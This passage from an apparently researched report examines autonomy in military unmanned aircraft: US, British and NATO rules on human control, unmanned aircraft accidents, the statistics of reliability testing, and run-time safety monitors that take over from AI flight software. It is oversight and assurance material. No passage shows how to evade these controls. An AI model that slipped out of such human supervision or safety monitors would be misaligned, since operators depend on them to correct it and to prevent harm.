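| An armed CCA whose software also selects the targets it attacks | Yes | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| A supervised weapon that shoots down missiles aimed at an unmanned tanker | Yes | No, because it defends an unmanned vehicle against objects |
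| An approved autonomous weapon with substantially different algorithms or surroundings | Yes | Yes, a new one if the change goes beyond the earlier approval |

The directive's testing rules could therefore apply to a route-planning program on an armed jet but not to the same program on a tanker. That is defensible for a rule about the use of force, but it means the directive gives no assurance about a fault that leaves four fighters without fuel.

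It is also unclear how often the senior review has taken place. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no programme had met the conditions or officials had waived the review, which the deputy secretary of defense may do for an urgent military need. Congress has since required notification of each waiver within 30 days, including its reason and expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

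#### Changes under way in 2026

In June 2026 the President ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers national security AI in general, including systems that aren't weapons. It requires all these systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". The definition doesn't specify how quickly operators must be able to act, or whether they must still be able to do so if the link is lost.

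The same order restricts who else may intervene. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects crews from a supplier that withdraws its software during a war. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous planning fault has to persuade the government to ground the aircraft, so the government needs someone ready to handle such requests.

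A Senate committee went further the same month in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene in it or shut it down. It would also require a fail-safe route to manual control and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. These provisions are much closer to what a supervisor needs than a requirement for "appropriate" judgment is. However, the committee made the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking the systems, and the Pentagon had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

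Software outside the directive must still meet ordinary safety and purchasing rules and follow a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which covers the Pentagon's AI projects more broadly. That memo is fairly weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements didn't match the memo's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Most had taken at least initial steps, and some projects were at an early stage. But by February the office that teaches people about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

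### British and NATO policy

Britain's promise about weapons leaves about as much room in practice as the American wording, though it sounds firmer. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence repeats that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, and it calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A House of Lords committee complained in 2023 that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes it hard to tell what the promise rules out.

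The larger difference is in support functions. The ministry's 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, covers AI throughout defence and makes senior officers responsible for how their organisations use it. It would cover planning software for an unarmed tanker if that software counts as AI, but might not cover a conventional route planner that made the same decision.

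NATO's 2021 strategy on AI commits its members to principles that include human responsibility and "governability", meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. Like the British directive, the principles apply to more than weapons. But NATO leaves each member to apply them and to review its own weapons. If a British unmanned aircraft took fuel from an American unmanned tanker, each country would apply its own rules to its own software, and neither set of rules would necessarily cover how the two programs behave together. The draft NATO refuelling procedures address part of this by stating who commands each move.

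### Do support functions prepare the way for independent use of force?

Human Rights Watch made the best-known early case against autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012, two days before the Pentagon signed its directive. The report called for a ban on weapons that could choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous even if it had a nominal human supervisor, when that person could do very little. An operator with too many aircraft is in that position. The report also urged governments to review technologies that could lead to such weapons from the start of development, and it listed the X-47B, with its planned ability to refuel, among the aircraft that showed movement toward them.

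Human Rights Watch was mainly concerned with weapons, but critics who apply the argument to support functions point out that a route determines what an aircraft encounters. Suppose the software can send an armed aircraft down either of two valleys and picks the one that saves four minutes of fuel. If that valley contains a busy civilian road, the operator will have to judge many more vehicles, and any mistakes will endanger the people using it. The operator may approve every attack individually but have had no say in which people were put at risk.

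Refuelling adds to the concern because the need for fuel normally limits how long a mission can last. An aircraft that must return after four hours comes back to people who can inspect it, update its orders and ask whether the task still makes sense. With repeated refuelling, it could stay in the air for a day on its original orders.

An example from Just Security shows why the age of an order matters. A commander sends drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It's unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of some 560 square kilometres. An aircraft that refuels could still be searching after three hours, when the area would be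 81 times as large and the tanks in it might belong to somebody else.

The usual answer is that people can set the aircraft's authority separately for each function and phase of a mission, as the Defense Science Board proposed. An aircraft might be allowed to choose its own route to a tanker but not to fire. Just Security describes one such weapon, Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator has to make the final decision to attack.

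This reply answers the claim that one kind of autonomy automatically leads to the other, but it is less convincing about how long the two will stay separate. Just Security itself observes that some weapons already have the technical ability to operate autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A change of policy can make such weapons autonomous without new engineering, and commanders would feel the most pressure to make that change when jamming had cut their links.

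CSIS agrees with the critics about where the decisions are made but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Bondar and Mande argue that software which assigns targets and directs weapons should count as a weapon under the directive, but they also want the United States to field it faster. Their definition is limited to software that can select and engage targets, yet they also say it would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, that would include a tanker's fuel planner, and senior review of every fuel planner would soon become a formality. A better trigger for senior review would be the software's ability to change which targets an armed aircraft is likely to meet, or how long an approval stays in force.

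Existing rules could also address much of the concern about refuelling. Since an attack has to stay within the time and area the commander intended, commanders could make approval to attack expire whenever an armed aircraft refuels. The aircraft would stay on patrol, but a person would have to look at the target again. This would restore the pause that returning to base used to provide, and would require only a short message. If jamming blocked the message, the aircraft could still watch but not fire, which some commanders would find unacceptable in a major war.

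### Who answers for a bad plan?

The directive makes the people who authorise, direct or operate weapons responsible for using them with appropriate care and within the law of war. It doesn't define appropriate care for an operator choosing among plans that nobody has time to check. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack on a tank elsewhere. *Losing Humanity* similarly objected in 2012 that it is unfair to punish commanders for something they could neither foresee nor prevent.

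A bad plan for an unarmed aircraft falls outside those rules, and US law makes it hard to hold anyone liable in court. Suppose the tanker in the earlier example, which moved to avoid a storm, leaves a fighter short of fuel and the pilot dies. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feres v. United States* (1950), the pilot's family generally can't sue the government for a death in the course of service. Under its decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which also concerned a military pilot's death, a manufacturer generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. This rule would be difficult to apply to learned planning software, because it is hard to specify precisely what such software will do.

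Responsibility inside the armed forces therefore matters most, and it should fall on whoever had the power to prevent the mistake. If the software used up a reserve that it should have protected, the supplier and the office that accepted the program are at fault. If a commander had told it to accept a smaller reserve, the commander answers for that choice. An operator who had a clear warning and two minutes to act should have to explain why they didn't. But if the operator had five aircraft in trouble and a queue of 12 minutes, whoever assigned five aircraft to one operator should have to explain instead.

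Investigators can only determine this if they know what the software considered and what the operator saw. The Senate committee's draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection. An equivalent record for mission planning would need to include the fuel reserve in force, who set it, which plans the software rejected and how long it gave a person to object.

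## What accidents have planning and flight software caused?

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the two CCA prototypes, crashed just after takeoff from an airport that its maker, General Atomics, owns in the California desert. The company's *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) put the time at about 1 p.m. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. Six weeks later, the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gave the cause as an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft".

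An autopilot needs both quantities to calculate how far to move the controls, just as it does when an aircraft takes on fuel in flight. The aircraft's resistance to a change of pitch is proportional to the distance between its centre of gravity and a point further back, called the neutral point. If the autopilot uses a value of 30 centimetres when the distance is really 15, a given movement of the tail will change the angle of the nose by roughly twice as much as the autopilot predicts. There may be time to correct the error at high altitude, but there is very little just after take-off.

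The company's phrase could describe several faults. The autopilot might have calculated the weight wrongly from good fuel readings, somebody might have loaded the wrong figures, or the software might have applied a wrong formula to the right figures. Faulty logic seems more likely than a loading error, because the remedy was a software change and Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. The company's announcement leaves out how high the aircraft climbed, what it did in the air and whether anyone on the ground tried to take over.

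The Air Force reviewed the accident with General Atomics, and its technical authorities endorsed the fix, but it does not appear to have published its own report. The explanation therefore comes from a company that was competing for a production contract at the time. It may well be right, but outsiders can't check it as they could a full accident report.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* notes that the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy software. OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless treats the crash as a malfunction of the aircraft's AI. Counts of AI accidents based on such entries will include some unrelated to AI.

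General Atomics resumed flights on 20 May, 44 days after the crash, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response vindicated a policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That policy is reasonable over an empty desert if the tests find the faults before the aircraft enters service. General Atomics and Anduril both won production contracts in June, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, so General Atomics had flown with the new software for only a few weeks when the Air Force awarded its contract.

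There is now a little more evidence that the fix works. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*, reported on 1 December that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target. Releasing the missile, which weighs about 150 kilograms, suddenly reduces the aircraft's weight and can shift its centre of gravity. The autopilot evidently handled the change, at least on that flight.

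### A taxi speed of 155 knots

The Global Hawk accident of 6 December 1999 is much better documented. *Innovative Development*, a history of the aircraft's test programme by the research institute RAND, says the accident began with a temperature problem in the electronics compartment. The crew ordered an early return to base, which switched the aircraft to its stored emergency instructions. Other traffic at Edwards Air Force Base in California then forced it to use a secondary set.

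The Global Hawk landed normally and stopped. It then followed its instructions for taxiing off the runway, which were to accelerate and turn right, as it would after a take-off. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* gives the commanded speed as 155 knots, or about 290 kilometres an hour. The aircraft ran off the runway, its nose gear collapsed, and it came to rest with its nose in the sand. Damage to the aircraft and its sensors came to about $5.3 million.

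Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, reported that the accident board blamed a software glitch, while RAND's history calls the accident a failure of mission planning. Both descriptions fit if the planning software put the wrong speed into the plan and nobody noticed. The flight computer followed the plan exactly. The crew could have prevented the accident by finding the wrong speed before the flight, but once the aircraft began to accelerate, they had little time to work out why.

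The number was also in a part of the plan that people were unlikely to check, the taxi instructions for a backup to an emergency return. This backup was one of many branches that the aircraft would probably never use. Preparing a single mission took weeks or months, and the Air Force's planning system had not been designed for flights with hundreds of route points. Test staff were working on five or more plans at a time. Members of the Air Force squadron helping with the tests said afterwards that they had expected planning to break down.

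The programme stopped flying until March 2000 and changed how it validated mission plans. The Air Force Flight Test Center took over formal responsibility for the tests from the manufacturer, because it no longer believed it could guarantee safety under the old arrangement.

### A command meant for another test

The same programme had lost a Global Hawk on 29 March 1999 because of its flight termination system, a safety device that lets people bring down a test aircraft they can no longer control before it reaches a town. About 20 minutes into the flight, the crew of an F-16 following the Global Hawk saw it roll onto its back at 400 miles an hour and dive into the desert. Thompson reported in *The Pentagon Capers* that it had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral.

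Another team, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, had tested the termination command while preparing for a later Global Hawk exercise. The aircraft received the command and could not distinguish it from one sent by its own controllers. According to Norris, the aircraft was more than 250 kilometres away, which would have been out of range if it had been flying lower. Over flat ground, the distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 times the square root of the height in metres, which gives about 225 kilometres from a height of 3 kilometres and 450 from 12.

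The rules did not account for an aircraft that could receive radio signals from so far away. FlightGlobal explains that test ranges had to coordinate radio frequencies only within their own training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different areas. Bad luck also contributed, because the manufacturer had abandoned the flight three days earlier and rescheduled it for the Monday, when the person who normally coordinated frequencies at Edwards was on leave. The accident report found that the manufacturer had not followed the notification procedures for the revised flight, although some participants told RAND that it had.

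In *Crash course*, a NASA book of case studies, Merlin (2013) argues that most accidents come from a series of events like this one. The Air Force changed its frequency procedures afterwards. RAND's history correctly adds that nobody could disregard the command, because there was no human in the loop. But requiring a person to approve the command over the data link would be a poor remedy, because the termination system exists for the moments when that link has failed.

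### The Fire Scout that did not turn back

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a small unmanned helicopter, from an airfield in southern Maryland. About 75 minutes into the flight, the operators lost the data link. The helicopter was programmed to return to the airfield and land, but it kept flying north-north-west for about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

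The operators could see that the aircraft wasn't following its instructions but couldn't correct it. They switched to a second ground control station, regained the link after about half an hour and ordered the helicopter home, where it landed safely. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the aircraft from following its lost-link procedure, and suspended Fire Scout flights while engineers worked on a fix.

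The Fire Scout incident caused no damage, so it doesn't appear in statistics that count accidents by cost. It is still a serious failure, because controllers and operators both rely on the lost-link procedure when nothing else is available. Unlike the December 1999 accident, in which the aircraft followed bad instructions, this incident happened because the software failed to follow good ones.

### Watchkeeper and the question of whether it has landed

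Five of the British Army's Watchkeeper surveillance aircraft crashed between October 2014 and June 2018, and military inquiries examined each crash. Watchkeeper landed automatically while a crew monitored it from the ground.

In the first, at an airfield in west Wales, the flight computer registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air. It then lowered the nose, as it was designed to do after touchdown, and drove the aircraft into the runway. The crew had earlier selected an override that disabled some automatic protections, including one that would have aborted the landing. A broadly similar crash happened in November 2015 at Boscombe Down, a test airfield in southern England.

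Two more aircraft crashed into the sea off Wales in February and March 2017. The inquiries linked these losses to bad weather and unreliable readings from the air-pressure sensors that the computer uses to calculate airspeed.

The fifth crash, in June 2018, would probably not have happened if the crew had left the Watchkeeper to its computer. The aircraft touched down, but the computer did not register the contact in time and started a climb for another landing attempt. The crew saw the aircraft heading for the grass beside the runway, believed it was still on the ground, and cut the engine. It was already airborne, and it glided into trees beyond the airfield.

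This mistake is easy to make from a control station. Merlin describes how the NASA test pilot Einar Enevoldson flew a large unmanned model of the F-15 fighter from the ground in 1973. Without the sensations of flight, he found that his workload rose and time seemed to speed up. His heart rate reached 130 to 140 beats a minute, compared with 70 to 80 in a typical test flight with the pilot on board. When he repeated the mission in a simulator, it had to run at one and a half times normal speed to feel the same. Watchkeeper's crew were supervising an automatic aircraft, which is less physical work, but they also lacked the sensations of flight and had only seconds to decide.

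### Sorting the causes

The main causes of these accidents were wrong data in a program that worked correctly, faulty logic, situations nobody had planned for, and people misreading what the aircraft was doing. Three more Global Hawk crashes are also relevant.

In June 2017 a Global Hawk broke up in the air near Lone Pine, California, 49 minutes after take-off, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation*. *False Navigation Data Caused Global Hawk to Nosedive, Break Apart* (2018) reports that one of the aircraft's navigation units had produced false data showing the left wing dropping. The aircraft responded to the false roll and ended up nose-down at full throttle. It then flew faster than its structure could withstand, according to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released*.

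A year later, a cracked oil line stopped the engine of another Global Hawk. Its pilot glided it towards Rota, in southern Spain, for almost an hour before it came down in the sea. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that investigators also criticised the approved mission plan, which had too few emergency airfields. A plan with more of them might have saved the aircraft.

| Accident | What went wrong | Kind of cause | What people could do |
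|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk, March 1999 | It obeyed a termination command from another test | Situation nobody planned for | Nothing after the command arrived |
| Global Hawk, December 1999 | The plan contained a taxi speed of 155 knots | Wrong data | Find the error before the flight |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | It ignored its lost-link instructions | Faulty logic | Reconnect from a second station |
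| Watchkeeper, 2014 and 2015 | The computer concluded too soon that it had landed | Faulty logic | Leave the automatic protections on (2014) |
| Watchkeeper, two in 2017 | False air data in bad weather | Wrong data | Avoid the weather |
| Global Hawk, 2017 | False data about roll | Wrong data | Very little |
| Watchkeeper, 2018 | The crew cut the engine in the air | Misreading the aircraft | Let it climb away |
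| Global Hawk, 2018 | The engine failed too far from a planned runway | Situation nobody planned for | Glide towards land |
| YFQ-42A, 2026 | The autopilot miscalculated weight and centre of gravity | Probably faulty logic | Not public |

How an accident is classified depends partly on which piece of software is examined. The Global Hawk's flight computer received the wrong taxi speed, which is a data error, but that speed probably came from a logic error in the planning software. Williams (2004) handled this problem in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* by letting an accident belong to more than one category. Watchkeeper's 2018 crash also belongs in two categories, because the crew would have had nothing to misread if the computer had registered the touchdown.

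Somebody could have foreseen both of these "situations nobody planned for", but no procedure required anyone to look for them. Engine failure is among the first things a planner should consider, and two test ranges with the same termination command were bound to interfere with each other eventually.

Human intervention had mixed results in these accidents. People rescued the Fire Scout, but only because a second control station was available and the helicopter had enough fuel to wait. In two of the Watchkeeper crashes, the crew removed a protection or stopped a working engine. In most of the other accidents, an override in the final seconds would have come too late. Checking the plan before take-off would have helped more often than a faster override, particularly in the December 1999 accident and the 2018 accident off Spain.

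Some accidents can't be classified by cause. In August 2011, the controller of a communications-relay version of the Global Hawk lost every link with it over Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that radar showed the aircraft flying on until it went out of control in ordinary turbulence and fell from 51,000 feet. Investigators found no clear cause. Losing the link may also cut off the data needed to explain an accident.

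In all of these accidents, the software was carrying out stored instructions or keeping the aircraft in the air, not making its own plan. The accidents are therefore good evidence about automation but not about mission autonomy software, which has flown too little to have much of a record.

### How often do large unmanned aircraft crash?

The US armed forces count their most serious accidents, called Class A mishaps, per 100,000 flight hours. A mishap is Class A if it kills or permanently and totally disables someone, destroys an aircraft other than a smaller unmanned one, or causes damage above a cost threshold. Air Force figures that the Washington Post published in 2014 put the rate at about 4.8 for the Predator and 3.2 for the Reaper, compared with 2.0 for the F-16 fighter and 1.5 for the F-15. Early unmanned aircraft had much higher rates. Pentagon figures from the early 2000s put the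 Predator's at about 32.

The 2014 figures are too old to use as current rates, and the Air Force has since retired the Predator. The Reaper's rate appears to have remained in the low single digits. On that basis, a mature unmanned aircraft has somewhat more accidents per flight hour than a fighter, though the gap is no longer enormous.

A rate per hour makes aircraft that fly long missions look safer, because take-off and landing are disproportionately dangerous. If a Reaper flight lasts 15 hours and an F-16 flight lasts an hour and a half, then at the 2014 rates the Reaper would have one major accident in about 2,100 flights and the F-16 one in about 33,000. The Reaper's rate is 1.6 times the F-16's per hour but 16 times the F-16's per flight. The hourly rate is more useful to a planner who wants an area watched for a month, and the rate per flight is more useful to people living beside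 the runway.

A fighter practises combat at low level and close to other aircraft, while a Reaper spends most of its time circling steadily. The gap in their accident rates would probably be wider if they flew the same missions. But the Reaper also has less backup equipment, because its designers had no crew on board to protect. Some of its extra accidents therefore result from a deliberate choice to build a cheaper aircraft.

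Cost thresholds distort the comparison in the other direction. A bird that ruins a fighter's engine can cause enough damage for a Class A mishap even if the pilot lands safely. The same event on a cheaper unmanned aircraft may fall below the threshold. The Pentagon also raised the threshold from $1 million to $2 million in 2009 and to $2.5 million in 2019, so some accidents that counted in 1999 would not count now. Other studies use different definitions, such as an Air Force study described by Adams (2005) that counted any damage above $20,000. Its researchers separated the data by service because the services operated their aircraft and investigated accidents differently.

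Accident rates for new aircraft are hard to estimate, mainly because the aircraft have flown so few hours. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recorded 719.4 flight hours for the Global Hawk during its first test programme, with one aircraft destroyed and another damaged in a taxi accident. One loss in 719.4 hours is a rate of 139 per 100,000 hours, but if crashes happen at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 775. Including the taxi accident doubles the rate to 278, but one mistyped or miscalculated speed doesn't make the aircraft half as safe.

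DarkStar, a stealthy aircraft in the same programme, had an even more extreme crash rate, equivalent to 133,000 per 100,000 hours. Its first flight showed significant problems that engineers did not sufficiently resolve before the second, and it crashed on take-off in April 1996 after flying for only 45 minutes in total. A rate based on so little flying is unhelpful, and one calculated from the single YFQ-42A loss would be similarly unhelpful. The YFQ-44A has made many flights without a reported crash, but too few to show that it is safer.

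Even a reliable accident rate would combine software faults with worn parts, bad weather and pilot error. The Global Hawk lost off Spain would count as one accident whether an analyst blamed the oil line or the missing airfields.

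## How could anyone show that these aircraft are reliable enough?

An accident-free record is convincing only if it is long, and software that changes often may never build up a long one. Engineers therefore have to combine flying hours with other evidence, such as proofs, simulations and independent safety monitors, each of which supports a narrower claim than "this aircraft is reliable".

### What airworthiness certification asks for

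An aircraft is airworthy if it is safe to fly in a known configuration and within stated limits. The US armed forces certify their own aircraft, largely against criteria in the Pentagon handbook MIL-HDBK-516. Engineers list what could go wrong, grade each hazard by severity, and show by analysis and testing that the worst ones are rare enough.

Civil regulators want each failure condition that would destroy an airliner to be less likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers show this by calculating from how often parts fail and what backups exist, rather than by flying for a billion hours. If each of two independent computers fails once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours.

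That calculation doesn't work for software, because two copies of the same program make the same mistake at the same moment. The civil standard for flight software, DO-178C, therefore focuses on how developers write and check the program. They must trace every requirement to code and to a test. At the strictest level, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For a decision with 10 yes-or-no conditions, this takes about 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

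This approach suits a program whose behaviour follows from its written logic. A neural network's behaviour depends largely on numbers set during training. Its code is mostly multiplication and addition, so a few tests can run every line and still show almost nothing about how the network behaves.

Developers can trace a conventional planner's code, but they can't test all the situations it may face. Suppose a plan depends on 20 quantities, such as fuel, wind and the tanker's position, and testers try 10 values of each. Testing every combination at a million cases a second would take about three million years. Those tests would cover only one decision, and software that replans makes a series of them, each changing the situation for the next.

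Testing a sample of cases helps, but similar cases can have different outcomes. In the earlier planning example, a headwind that added five minutes to the flight left the fuel reserve intact, but one that added six cut into it.

### How much flying would be enough?

If losses happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying *T* hours without one is

P = exp(−λ*T*)

To claim with 95% confidence that the true loss rate is below λ, testers need enough flight hours without a loss that an aircraft with a loss rate of λ would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. This takes about *T* = 3/λ hours, or 300,000 hours for a limit of one loss per 100,000 hours. A fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year would need 30 years.

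For refuelling, testers count contacts instead of hours. If each contact succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*, and testers need that chance to be at most 5%.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Evidence with no failure | Evidence with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 losses per 100,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 47,000 hours |
| Fewer than 1 loss per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 474,000 hours |
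| At least 99% of contacts succeed | 299 contacts | 473 contacts |
| At least 99.9% of contacts succeed | About 3,000 contacts | About 4,740 contacts |

The refuelling record falls far short of this. At this level of confidence, the X-47B's one reported transfer is consistent with a success rate as low as 5%. Even if all 120 of Airbus's dry contacts had succeeded at the first attempt, they would support only a claim that the success rate is at least about 97.5%. That claim would also cover only control of the boom, because the system did not fly either aircraft.

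An aircraft that meets the requirement may also fail the test. One with a true rate of half a loss per 100,000 hours is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a loss. An aircraft ten times as safe as required would pass about three times in four.

Testers need separate limits for missed contacts and collisions. A receiver that misses the drogue and backs away has failed to refuel but has endangered nobody. A run of 299 good contacts shows that misses are rare. It also shows that collisions happen in fewer than 1% of contacts, but that limit is too high to show that the tanker crew is safe.

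All these figures assume that the software and the conditions stay the same and that one hour's outcome doesn't affect the next. Shared software can badly violate the last assumption. In February 2007, a group of F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan lost their navigation and other systems when they crossed the International Date Line, and had to follow their tankers back. No amount of flying over the United States would have revealed that fault, and it affected several aircraft at once.

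### What other evidence can prove

In its 2017 roadmap the Department of Defense accepted that no single method would be adequate for all future autonomous systems. It repeated five goals from a 2015 research strategy:

- better tools for writing and analysing requirements;
- designs that rest on evidence;
- evidence that accumulates from research through to operational testing;
- prediction of, and recovery from, bad behaviour in flight;
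- structured arguments that a system is safe.

The third goal would reduce the amount of flying needed the most, but the Department conceded that recording test results in a form that later testers could reuse remained an "elusive" problem.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software behaves in millions of chosen cases | Whether reality contains cases the model lacks |
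| Formal verification | That a program obeys a stated rule for every input in a stated range | Whether the rule and the model of the aircraft are right |
| Run-time assurance | That the aircraft stays within set limits, whatever the main software commands | Whether the sensors work and the mission succeeds |
| Staged release of authority | That failures have been rare enough at the present stage | What will happen with more authority |
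| Monitoring in service | Whether warning signs are becoming more common | Faults that give no warning |

Simulation is especially useful for rare dangers, because testers can create them as often as they like. Suppose severe gusts occur in one refuelling in 1,000. Testers can simulate 1,000 refuellings that all have such a gust, instead of the million random ones they would otherwise need. If the probe strikes the rim of the drogue in 20 of those 1,000, the estimate is about one gust-related strike in 50,000 refuellings. But if severe gusts really occur in one refuelling in 100, the true figure is one in 5,000, and more simulation with the same assumption won't correct the error.

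The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, says the Pentagon should invest in a credible "synthetic range" for autonomous systems, where testers could connect real software and hardware to a simulated battle. The office also insists that programmes check their simulations against physical tests. In fiscal 2025 it rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because they lacked the resources for such checks.

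Formal verification replaces testing on a sample of cases with a mathematical proof. Engineers might prove, for example, that a planning program never issues a plan in which the aircraft lands with less than its fuel reserve. But if the program underestimates how much fuel the engine burns, the aircraft can still run short even though the proof is valid.

Proofs about neural networks are possible but difficult. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental networks for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, which is tiny by current standards. The proofs also covered only the networks, not errors in their inputs, such as a wrong height from a radar.

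With staged release, people give the software more authority as evidence of its reliability builds up. A new planner might first run in "shadow mode", in which it makes plans that nobody carries out and engineers compare them with what the crew did. It might then fly over an empty range, later with a person approving each change of plan, and only after that beside crewed aircraft. Each stage limits the harm from a mistake. The stages test the software only if somebody sets the pass mark before the results come in, which the Air Force's 2009 plan did not do. A stage of 100 hours without a loss, for example, would support only a claim of fewer than three losses per 100 hours.

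Once the aircraft are in service, engineers can track events that are more common than crashes, such as missed contacts or emergency manoeuvres. Suppose the safety monitor intervened 20 times in the 10,000 hours before a software update and 50 times in the 10,000 hours after it. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and engineers would see it long before they could detect a change in the loss rate. However, they can only guess how many interventions correspond to one crash.

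### A monitor that can take over

Run-time assurance is the method most relevant to software that nobody can fully verify. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems, until engineers can prove more about neural networks. The paper names ASTM standard F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first recommendations for certifying run-time monitors. The 2017 roadmap favoured the same approach for the most adaptive systems, because testers could then concentrate on a simpler, more predictable mechanism.

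A monitor can check that the aircraft always has an escape route. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that calculates the path of a backup manoeuvre and makes sure that it ends somewhere safe.

Suppose a jet flies straight towards a closed border at 200 metres per second. Its fallback is a 45-degree banked turn, followed by a flight to a holding point. Ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

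1. It predicts where the jet will be if it obeys the main software's next command.
2. It calculates whether the fallback turn would still clear the border from there.
3. If so, it lets the command through. If not, it starts the turn and ignores the main software until the jet is safely on its way to the holding point.

The turn carries the jet about 4.1 kilometres forward before it begins to move away from the border. Rolling into the turn takes perhaps two seconds, which adds 0.4 kilometres, and a tailwind of 20 metres per second adds another 0.7. The monitor must therefore start the turn at least 5.2 kilometres from the border.

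Engineers can check this calculation without knowing anything about the main software, which is the method's biggest attraction. But the guarantee depends on the calculation's assumptions. If the tailwind is 40 metres per second, the jet overshoots the border by more than 700 metres. A false satellite position could cause the same error without any wind.

The same idea can protect an aircraft's fuel reserve. In the earlier example, aircraft B reached the road after 95 minutes, and the commander wanted it to watch for an hour before refuelling. A monitor that required enough fuel to fly the 50 minutes home and land with a 30-minute reserve would send B back at minute 130, after 35 minutes over the road. It would do so even with a working tanker nearby. A looser rule that counted the tanker's fuel would let B finish the task, but B would again depend on a hose that might jam.

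A monitor has to be strict enough to prevent accidents without interfering so often that the aircraft becomes unusable. Auto GCAS, a system on US Air Force F-16s, pulls the fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. It contains no machine learning. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations*, it waits until after a pilot would have acted, so that it rarely interferes with a mission. Its designers also wanted pilots to understand what it was doing.

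The right fallback also depends on the situation. A hard turn is sensible near a border but dangerous during refuelling, when a receiver with its probe in the drogue has to back straight out. A monitor therefore has to identify the phase of flight, and if it gets the phase wrong, it could start the wrong manoeuvre.

### What the X-62A flights showed

The best flight evidence comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly while a safety pilot stands by. If the software goes outside set limits, monitors on the aircraft can disconnect it and return control to the pilot.

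In April 2024 DARPA announced that software trained by machine learning had flown the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. The programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The software was developed impressively quickly, but each version flew very little.

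*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a later series of flights, between 9 and 20 September 2024, that tested the safety layer itself, a filter called Guardrails. When a command would have led towards a limit, the filter blended it with the output of a backup controller, so the change was less abrupt than a full takeover. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to exceed the limits.

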